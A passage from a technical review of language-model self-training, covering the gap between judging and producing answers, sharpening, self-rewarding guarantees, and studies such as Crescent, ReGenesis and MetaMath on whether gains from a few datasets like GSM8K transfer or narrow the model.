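Selection almost tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but did not improve the smaller models' accuracy. Even an easy check is useful only if the model has learned to carry it out, and Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many checked mathematics solutions in pre-training but few checked Sudoku grids.

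Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can learn to recognise a correct fact before they can produce it. Some researchers reason instead that a model either knows a piece of trivia or doesn't, so having it judge its own answers adds little. The study trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found similar behaviour in leading models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half of the time. When shown scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

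The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given. A model that has learned a wrong score tends to give that score and then accept it. Only the test on the model's own answers matches a self-training loop, so the factual gap in GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it could train itself to recall more scores.

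### From selected answers to a better model

If training reproduced the selected answers perfectly, the model's improvement in a round would equal the gap. In practice, some quality may be lost:

$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\;\ge\;\text{gap}(f_t,f_t)-\varepsilon$$

where $f_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the error in imitating the selected answers. Song and colleagues note that this error is often small.

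The improvement can also be larger than the gap. In the first round of the loop on GSM8K, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models gained more than selection could explain. The extra gain came from putting answers in the format the test required. A higher score after training therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from its own judgements. An experimenter can isolate the contribution of those judgements by measuring the gap before training.

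Better selection can widen the gap. Different ways of judging tend to make different mistakes, so an answer that passes two is more likely to be right. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, judging by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, and written scoring gave a gap of 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

### Why the gap closes

The claim that every round of training leaves room for further improvement has the weakest support. In Song and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the answers also became less varied. When the score was the probability of "Correct", the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

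One reason the gains stop is that a model can get better at answering without getting better at judging answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers did not make it better at checking them. After a few rounds, many of the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones the judge accepts. The paper also reports that models trained to check their answers became better at producing them. Self-training might therefore keep helping for longer if it trained the judge too, but this would require reliable labels for the judgements. Meta-Rewarding, which took those labels from the model itself, ended up with a judge that gave almost everything a high score.

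*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the slowdown mathematically. In its equations, the gap between solving and verifying drives improvement in both abilities, so progress slows as the gap narrows. The gap may level off before it reaches zero.

Confidence can also become a worse guide to correctness. In Sumit and colleagues' unfiltered loop, accuracy on the 20% of test questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A loop that selects answers by confidence would then rely on a signal that its own training makes less reliable. When the researchers selected answers this way, the model became even more overconfident, although they again ran the test only once.

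### Sharpening

A model may judge answers better than it produces them, even though the same weights do both. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest this is because a model can easily compute the probability of a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but may need an enormous search to find the most likely answer.

Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete solution has a probability of 0.36. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it starts with A and never reaches the solution with the highest probability. Huang, Block and colleagues consider such solutions a form of hidden knowledge. Training that moves probability towards them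 is called sharpening, and it helps if the most likely answers also tend to be correct.

The effect has a simple form when the reward for an answer is its log-probability. The best policy under the objective with a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. With $r=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

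If $\beta$ is 1, a round squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. For example, a model might face two problems, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. On the first, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.25 and 0.15. The squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which sum to 0.445, so the right answer's new probability is 0.36/0.445, or 0.81. On the second, it gives the right answer 0.35 and the wrong ones 0.45 and 0.20.

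| Round | Right answer, first problem | Right answer, second problem | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Mean accuracy rises for two rounds, even though the model is getting worse at the second problem. In the third round, accuracy on the first problem has almost no room left to rise, and the mean falls. It eventually approaches 0.50, where the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second. A majority vote over many answers from the original model would give the same result, so in the long run this kind of training teaches the model to give its original majority answer every time.

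The example treats each final answer as a single response. In real models, many solutions can lead to the same answer, so the choice of reward matters. Suppose six solutions with a probability of 0.1 each lead to the right answer, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer wins a vote by 0.6 to 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of the individual solutions gives a total of 0.06 for the right answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so the right answer's share drops to 27%.

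### How well sharpening fits the evidence

Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether likely answers are good answers by sampling up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It also beat picking the most likely token at each step on at least one task per model, though not for every combination. With weak models, an answer's probability was little help in identifying good answers. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the method favoured short answers that left out the reasoning, because each additional token can only lower an answer's probability.

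SFT on the selected answers then transferred some of the benefit to the model. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH relative to its original step-by-step choices, but by only 2% on GSM8K. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller in normal use.

The original model must also produce the most likely answer often enough for the loop to find it. An answer with a probability of 1 in 200 takes 200 attempts to find, on average. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid this repeated sampling. Reinforcement learning that actively explores unusual answers can avoid it for some simplified types of model.

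Two more papers support the sharpening account. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure by Karan and Du that samples from a sharpened distribution without training the model. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks rivals that of strong reinforcement learning, which suggests that the original model already had much of the ability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines a range of rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. It concludes that they all sharpen the initial distribution, which helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and reinforces errors when it doesn't.

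Some results go beyond what sharpening each problem separately could produce. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, without using the answers. The average share of attempts that gave the majority answer rose from 0.68 to 0.81, as expected from sharpening. But the majority answer was also correct more often after training, and the model solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts.

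Squaring the probabilities of a model's answers to a problem can never make a less likely answer the most likely one. But a language model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning to use a method more reliably on one problem can help it solve others. The model may also have had some chance of solving the newly solved problems before training. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time.

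### What the January 2026 guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the mathematical analysis to repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of $n$ instructions, and a DPO-style loss trains it to match the difference between their log-probabilities. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the ideal result of each update.
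- The probability of the model's likeliest answer never falls below some $c>0$, for any instruction in any round.
- The log-probability of the likeliest answer always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma>0$.

The starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, the average over instructions of 1 divided by the probability of its likeliest answer. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large $\kappa_0$. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the likeliest answer after $T$ rounds. With high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

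$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{c^{-1/2}+q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

The left side is the share of instructions on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. The second term in the numerator shrinks with each round because $q$ is less than 1. For example, with 10,000 instructions and $c$ at 0.01, each further round divides that term by about 3.3. The paper concludes that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

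The definitions limit that benefit, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the second term in the numerator is never larger than the first.

More importantly, the theorem concerns how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it perfectly, so in the worked example, the loss of the second problem would count as success. The log-probability reward uses no known answers, human preferences or separate judgements of quality. It also differs from the reward in the original Self-Rewarding experiments, where the model graded answers with a written rubric after training on human rankings. The guarantee can help explain why a loop settles, but not why those models' win rates rose.

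### Crescent: a loop without seed questions

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, tried to remove as much outside help as possible. Their method, Crescent, has three steps before SFT:

1. A one-line prompt asks the model for a varied word problem that needs several steps of reasoning.
2. A program compares the problems by meaning, and the model rewrites any that are too similar to an earlier one.
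3. The model answers each problem five times, and a majority vote selects the answer for training.

The researchers generated 50,000 problems with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 75,000 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows each model's accuracy on GSM8K before and after training on its own data.

| Model | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18.8% → 23.2% | 23.0% → 25.1% |
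| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.5% → 63.3% | 75.8% → 77.6% |

The 29-point gain is weaker evidence of self-improvement than it appears, because Llama-3 already solved 75.8% of the problems before Crescent training when its prompt contained five examples. Most of the gain therefore came from making an existing ability available without examples. The 1.8-point improvement with examples is a better estimate of what Crescent added.

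Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the larger gain more favourably. They had GPT-4o examine the 453 problems that Llama-3 solved only after training. It attributed just 63 of the corrections to better formatting and the rest to fixing mistakes such as miscalculating or losing track of quantities. That rules out formatting as the main cause, but a model can also make such mistakes on problems it solves when prompted differently. Better prompts without examples raised the original model's score only to 45.1%, so instructions alone did not easily bring out the ability.

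The selection steps were essential. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy was 73.0% without the vote and 71.1% without removing similar problems, compared with 75.8% for the untrained model. More data stopped helping after 75,000 problems. On five tests outside mathematics, scores rose or fell by less than two points, so Crescent shows no sign of serious narrowing.

Crescent still had some outside help. Meta had already post-trained both models, and a separate small model measured the similarity of the problems.

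### How close self-made labels come to true ones

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much worse a self-training loop performs without an answer key. They used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. A program generates the puzzles with known solutions, and adding people makes them harder.

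The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers trained it with DPO on pairs where the verdicts were clear. One round raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 31.0% to 40.7%. Repeated rounds raised it to 44.1%, and ordering the puzzles from easy to hard raised it to 44.8%. Training with the true solutions raised accuracy to 53.3%, so the best self-judged version achieved about three-fifths of that gain.

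Some of the improvement carried over to harder puzzles. After one round of training on puzzles with two or three people, accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. This gain reflects more than a change of format, but the transfer is still within one kind of puzzle.

Model size mattered here too. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% by revising its answers after its own feedback, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. A capable enough judge can therefore nearly replace an answer key on some tasks. But on a broader set of reasoning problems, the gains were modest and scores sometimes fell.

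### Learnable information gain

A loop without an answer key also needs some way to tell when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure of how much new material each round contains. After every round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the next round's data. If $\bar\ell_{t-1}(D)$ is the average negative log-probability per token that the small model from round $t-1$ gives to the data $D$, the learnable information gain is

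$$C_t=\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_t)-\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

A positive value means that the new data are harder to predict than the old. If the small model fits the old data exactly, the measure equals

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$ and $H$ its entropy, which measures how varied the data are.

In R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 28.9% by round 15. Across six loops, $C_t$ dropped below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. The best possible stopping points would have added only 0.8 points. The rule prevents most of the later loss in accuracy, but it doesn't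 enable the loop to keep improving.

The name "learnable information" overstates what the formula measures. Random text would score highly because it is hard to predict, although a model could learn nothing useful from it. Two rounds can also differ when the value is zero. If one round is split evenly between two kinds of question and the next contains only one of them, the KL term is log 2 and the entropy falls by log 2, so $C_t$ is zero. A value of zero is still a useful warning sign, since both repetition and loss of variety are reasons to stop.

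### Latent ability and new knowledge

A model can discover things it could not previously state without violating the data-processing inequality. A model that can multiply two large numbers with careful working might train itself to do so more reliably, because the answer follows from rules it knows. But it cannot learn the result of a football match played after its training data ended, however many rounds of self-training it goes through. That information has to come from outside, such as from a document, a person or a stronger model.

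Crescent directly compares the gains from training a model on its own output and on a stronger model's. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on GSM8K rose from 23.0% to 25.1% after training on 50,000 of its own problems and answers. It rose to 44.8% with 50,000 from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generated by the same method, so the weaker model could learn far more arithmetic than it did from its own data.

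Wang, Li and colleagues likewise found that outside data helped after a loop had run out of new material. They selected examples that resembled the questions the model was getting wrong and that its recent training data didn't cover. Adding these examples raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 53.6 to 55.7.

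## What happens when the data grow from a few datasets such as GSM8K

A self-training loop can turn GSM8K's 7,500 training problems into hundreds of thousands of new examples. A model trained on them can improve on GSM8K while getting worse on MATH, as LANCE's baselines did.

### What counts as narrowing

A self-training loop narrows a model only if out-of-domain scores stay flat or fall while in-domain scores rise. If out-of-domain scores also rise, but by much less, the gain transfers weakly, which is a milder problem.

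Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, put a number on transfer. For a group $g$ of tests, they average the relative gains and divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}$$

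where $B_g$ is the set of tests in the group and $R_b$ the score on test $b$. If mathematics scores rise by 50% and programming scores by 10%, this Transferability Index is 20 for programming. A negative value means that the other scores fell while mathematics improved. The sign is more reliable than the size, because relative gains are huge on tests where a model starts near zero. One model in the study had an index of 741.5 for reasoning outside mathematics, mostly because its score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3 while its mathematics scores rose by only 18% on average.

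Several other problems can resemble narrowing or occur with it, but each needs its own measurement.

| Problem | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set contamination | the training data include test questions or close copies | the score drops on fresh variants of the test questions |
| Forgetting | the model loses an ability it had | a score below the original model's on a task it could already do |
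| Low output diversity | the model's answers to one question become alike | pass@1 holds or rises while pass@N falls |
| Model collapse | training on generated text, generation after generation, removes rare content and adds errors | the model predicts fresh human text worse with each generation |

Forgetting is one cause of narrowing, but a model can also narrow without forgetting anything if it improves in-domain while its other abilities stay the same. Contamination makes the in-domain gain look larger than it is. Model collapse eventually damages in-domain performance too, but it requires repeated training on generated text, so a single round of data generation can't cause it.

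### Four ways to reuse one problem

In one GSM8K problem, James buys five packs of beef that weigh four pounds each, at $5.50 per pound. He pays 5 × 4 × $5.50 = $110. The table shows four ways to make a new training example from it.

| Change | New example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| new solution | Each pack costs 4 × 5.50 = $22, so five cost $110. | original answer key |
| rewording | What is James's bill for five four-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound? | original answer key |
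| changed numbers | James buys three six-pound packs at $4.50 a pound. What does he pay? | new calculation ($81) |
| reversed question | James pays $110 for *x* four-pound packs at $5.50 a pound. What is *x*? | the number removed from the question (5) |

Changing the numbers in a problem creates one whose answer nobody has worked out yet. The other three changes come with a known answer, so a program can check the solutions. New solutions and rewordings leave the problem unchanged, but the reversed question makes the solver work backwards from the total.

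*MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used new solutions, rewordings and reversed questions, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Reversed questions helped most once there were plenty of solutions. LLaMA-2-7B reached 59.6% on GSM8K with 80,000 new solutions. Another 20,000 solutions added only 0.1 points, and 20,000 rewordings added 0.4. Adding 20,000 reversed questions instead raised the score by 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on how they were phrased.

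*MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the problems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to alter the numbers, introduce fractions or percentages, combine concepts, add conditions or make the problem more complex. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a three-page letter twice a week. In the version with an added condition, he also sends each friend a five-page letter on holidays. The new problems had no answer key, so the researchers mostly relied on GPT-4's answers. Of the five changes, making the problem more complex raised GSM8K scores the most.

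### Whether MuggleMath and MetaMath disagree

The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on augmented GSM8K data improves performance on MATH. Li and colleagues found that it helped little or not at all, while Yu and colleagues found that it worked better than SFT on the original GSM8K data. Both trained LLaMA-2-7B with SFT, but under different conditions.

| | MuggleMath | MetaMath |
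|---|---|---|
| Augmentation of GSM8K | altered and harder problems | new solutions, rewordings, reversed questions |
| Further training on MATH | yes | no |
| MATH test problems | 500 | 5,000 |
| GSM8K score, original → augmented data | 41.6% → up to 68.4% | 41.6% → 64.4% |
| MATH score, original → augmented data | 6.0% → 5.6% to 8.4% | 3.0% → 5.7% |

In the MuggleMath experiments, models trained first on original or augmented GSM8K data, then on the MATH training set. The best augmented version of LLaMA-2-7B solved 12 more of the 500 test problems than the version trained on the original data. Two other augmented versions scored about the same as that baseline. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 9.4% with the original data, and no augmented version did better. A test of 500 problems can't reliably detect a gain of one or two points at this level of accuracy.

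MetaMath's test was larger and could detect such a gain. LLaMA-2-7B scored 2.5% on MATH before any fine-tuning and 3.0% after SFT on the original GSM8K data. Adding new solutions and rewordings raised the score to 4.4%, and adding reversed questions raised it to 5.7%. The rise from 3.0% to 5.7% is about 135 problems, too many to be chance. But the model still failed on 94% of the test, while augmenting the MATH training set in the same way raised the score to 17.7%.

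The results are therefore compatible. MetaMath shows that augmented GSM8K data slightly improve the MATH score of a model that never trains on MATH. MuggleMath finds no clear benefit for a model that does, perhaps because the MATH data already teach whatever the GSM8K data would have added. The effect of MATH data on GSM8K scores fits this explanation. In MetaMath, training on augmented MATH data without any GSM8K data raised the GSM8K score from 13.8% to 34.6%. In MuggleMath, where the model also trained on GSM8K, 300,000 augmented MATH examples raised the score only from 42.5% to 45.4%. MetaMath's reversed questions, which MuggleMath lacked, may account for some of the remaining difference.

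Neither study found narrowing in the strict sense, because MATH scores did not clearly fall. Both found weak transfer. MetaMath's GSM8K score rose by 22.8 points and its MATH score by 2.7. (The Transferability Index would be 164, which suggests excellent transfer, but only because the MATH score started at 3.0%.)

Transfer to other collections of school word problems was much stronger. Compared with SFT on the original GSM8K data, MuggleMath's augmented data raised LLaMA-2-7B's score from 31.9% to 70.9% on SVAMP and from 60.0% to 89.8% on MAWPS. On TabMWP, whose problems include tables, the score rose only from 27.8% to 35.6%. In Li and colleagues' plot of LLaMA-2-7B's internal representations, the augmented problems occupied the same region as GSM8K, while most MATH problems lay outside it.

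These experiments test distillation rather than self-improvement, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the training data. They show that GSM8K data isn't good preparation for MATH, even when a stronger model helps produce it.

### ReGenesis: from general guidelines to specific solutions

Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *ReGenesis*, studied narrowing in a model that trains on its own solutions. They suspected that earlier methods taught reasoning patterns too closely tied to the training task. Their method makes the model approach each question in many ways:

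1. The researchers supply 25 general guidelines, such as advice to break a problem into smaller parts.
2. The model adapts each guideline to the question. For a question about wages, a suggestion to list ideas becomes a suggestion to list ideas about hourly pay and overtime.
3. The model turns the adapted guideline into an outline of the reasoning, without solving the problem.
4. It follows the outline to write a full solution.
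5. A program keeps up to five solutions that reach the known answer. If none of the 25 does, the model tries again with the answer as a hint. It sees the hint only while adapting the guideline and writing the outline, which reduces the risk of a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

SFT then trains the same model on the solutions. The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and five training datasets, one at a time: GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, two sets of logic and science questions, and one of common-sense questions. Six other tests measured out-of-domain performance. Three also covered mathematics, and the others covered logic, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another.

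The comparison included earlier methods such as STaR, in which a model imitates a few worked examples and trains on those of its own solutions that reach the known answer. It also included the method from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, modified to use known answers instead of a majority vote. The table shows the results of training on GSM8K, with each score based on a majority vote over 15 answers. BIG-Bench Hard is the logic test among the six.

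| Training on GSM8K | GSM8K | Average of six other tests | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.0% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| final answers only | 15.2% | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* | 66.3% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| STaR | 66.0% | 60.5% | 47.4% |
| ReGenesis | 76.6% | 69.0% | 69.3% |

Both earlier self-training methods narrowed the model, raising its GSM8K score by about six points while slightly lowering its average on the other tests. STaR lost 13 points on BIG-Bench Hard, much more than its average loss. ReGenesis raised scores on both GSM8K and the other tests.

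Across all five training datasets, Peng and colleagues report that existing methods lowered out-of-domain performance by an average of 4.6%, while ReGenesis raised it by 6.1%. The 4.6% figure overstates the harm from self-training because it appears to include training on final answers without reasoning, which lowered the average by 11.0 points. Of the earlier self-training methods, the one from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* lowered the average by 3.1 points, and STaR raised it by 0.8. The effects also varied with the training dataset.

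The guidelines and outlines both seem to matter. Removing the outlines lowered the GSM8K-trained model's average on the six other tests from 69.0% to 62.5%, and removing the adaptation of guidelines lowered it to 63.7%. ReGenesis's data also showed more varied strategies than STaR's when Mistral sorted samples of the training solutions by strategy. This supports the explanation that variety in reasoning helps a model transfer what it learns, even if the questions come from one dataset.

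But people wrote the 25 guidelines, so much of that variety came from outside the model. The method also depended heavily on known answers. When it used majority votes instead, it scored 62.8% on GSM8K, only half a point higher than the method in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. The researchers didn't test how well that version transferred.

Some of the improvement may also come from making existing abilities easier to use. Before training, the Mistral model solved 68.3% of GSM8K in single attempts when its prompt included three worked examples, while the ReGenesis model solved 63.6% in single attempts without examples. The same may be true of a second experiment, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained about 6.5 points on the six other tests. Most of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where ReGenesis raised its score from 36.5% to 70.1% and STaR raised it almost as much, to 69.4%.

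### The argument that few datasets lead to narrow gains

The case for expecting narrowing has four premises:

1. Problems generated from a few datasets share the templates of those datasets.
2. Problems with the same template require the same skills.
3. Generating more data therefore gives the model more practice on the same structure.
4. Selection favours easy problems, which the model can already solve.

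If all four hold, training should strengthen a few skills the model mostly has and do little for the rest.

The premise about templates has good support. MuggleMath's augmented problems stayed close to GSM8K even though GPT-4 was instructed to vary them, and R-Zero, which uses no seed problems, produced more and more duplicates. Deliberately changing the structure of problems, as with reversed questions, can partly overcome this.

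Problems that share a template often require the same skills, as with the two problems about painted houses that have the same solution. But one problem can draw on different skills, because a solver can approach it in several ways. ReGenesis obtained broader gains from GSM8K by varying the approach instead of the questions.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) examined the effect of repeated practice by fine-tuning Gemma 2 27B, a pre-trained Google model, on GSM8K questions with either human solutions or correct solutions the model had written. It then tested the model on pairs of linked problems, in which the answer to one is needed to solve the other. Scores on these pairs rose during the first 100 training steps but had dropped by step 400, while the ordinary GSM8K score kept rising. Training on the model's own solutions generally led to higher scores on both tests than training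 on human solutions, so the self-generated text did not cause the drop.

A self-training loop does not have to favour easy questions. A majority-vote filter keeps questions the model already answers consistently, but R-Zero and KITE select harder ones. In MuggleMath, new versions of hard GSM8K problems raised LLaMA-2's scores more than new versions of easy ones did.

Ying, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Instructors*, had GPT-4 examine Mistral-7B-Instruct's mistakes on three datasets, including GSM8K and a set of programming tasks, and write new training examples to correct them. Mistral initially scored 28.6% on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Three rounds of training on the new examples raised its score to as much as 43.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on the original datasets lowered it to 22.6%. GPT-4 examples that didn't target Mistral's mistakes raised the score to 37.8%,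 so most of the improvement didn't depend on targeting.

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless practising a few skills improves only those skills. Two studies from 2025 test this directly.

### Mathematics-only training by two methods

Huan and colleagues first examined more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most models that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer the gains to other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained with SFT, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

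These models differed in many ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by SFT from correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The other learned with GRPO, which rewarded the model when its own solutions reached the known answer.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
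|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The SFT and GRPO versions both became much better at mathematics and somewhat better at science questions. But the SFT version became much worse at programming, following instructions and spotting false content, while the GRPO version showed no such losses in these tests. Training only on mathematics therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at other tasks.

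The SFT version seems to have applied its mathematical habits everywhere. When asked for a resignation email, it deliberated at length, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its HaluEval score of 2.3 also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, rather than that it had lost all the relevant knowledge. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the original model's token probabilities was about 15 times as large for an SFT version trained on shorter solutions as for the GRPO version (0.283 compared with 0.019).

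However, the experiment changed both the training method and the source of the solutions. SFT used another model's solutions, while GRPO used the model's own on-policy solutions. SFT on a model's own solutions might produce less drift, so the results don't show that SFT itself caused the drift. They also don't show whether GRPO would transfer as well with self-made labels, or whether mixing topics in on-policy self-training would help further.

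### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) pose the most striking challenge to the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. At every step, the model generated 1,024 new solutions and was rewarded for each one that reached the expected answer.

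In one of the problems, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the solver must find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key says 12.8. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the work, and 58% of its attempts ended in 12.7.

Training on the best single problem, one from geometry, raised the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Accuracy rose in every subject in MATH. Training on the sail problem, which is algebra, raised accuracy in number theory from 24.2% to 79.0%. Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% within 100 steps, but the test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that.

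This shows that gains can extend beyond the kinds of problem in the training data, and that heavy repetition doesn't always narrow a model. Training on the single geometry problem even helped outside mathematics, raising the score on ARC-Easy, a school science test, from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems narrowed the model instead, lowering the score to 42.2%.

But much of the gain came from learning to put the final answer in the required format rather than from better reasoning. The untrained model did this only 60% of the time on these problems, and it often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer in the right format, correct or not, accuracy rose to 65.4%. Rewarding the expected answer to the sail problem brought it to 72.8%. By this comparison, about four-fifths of the gain required no information about which answers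 were right. The remaining seven points are still a real benefit from training on one problem.

The starting model also matters. Training on the sail problem alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to only 45.8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the specialised mathematical training, reached 43.6% with the sail problem but 57.2% with the 1,209 problems. One example seems to be enough mainly when a model already has most of the ability, so the experiment does not show that a narrow dataset can teach skills the model lacks.

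The label in the experiment was also nearly correct and came from an outside source, which a self-labelling loop can't count on. When the researchers replaced 12.8 with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the best MATH accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% with the original label. With an absurd label that the model never produced, and so was never rewarded for, it was 64.4%. The plausible wrong answer therefore did more harm than a label that gave no reward, and when a majority vote is wrong, its answer is likely to be a plausible one.

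*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the single-example result to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines and a wider range of skills did better than any natural one. Training on one sample also outperformed training on larger datasets in these experiments. For this kind of reinforcement learning, the range of skills in the data may matter more than the number of problems. This supports the concern about shared skills but weakens the case against small datasets.

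## What repeated rounds do to variety and transfer

When training runs in a loop, each round's model writes the answers used to train the next, so whatever one round makes rarer is less likely to appear in later data. This differs from enlarging GSM8K once and training a model on the result, where the data stay fixed. Scores on the trained task can keep rising even as the data become less varied. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found that repeated rounds made models more accurate but their solutions less varied, and sometimes made the models worse at unfamiliar problems, a pattern they call "self-improvement reversal".

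### Repeated SFT, repeated DPO and a mixture

The study covered three pre-trained models and four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Each run used one model and one dataset. The first round was SFT on the dataset's own solutions, which produced the starting model. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and a program checked them against the known answers. The researchers compared three ways of training on the results:

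- Iterative SFT trains the model on its correct answers.
- Iterative DPO trains it on pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem.
- The alternating version switches between SFT and DPO from round to round.

The verifier checks final answers against known ones, so wrong answers never enter the data as correct. Occasionally a solution with faulty reasoning passes because its final answer is right, but apart from those cases, wrong labels can't explain any harm in these experiments.

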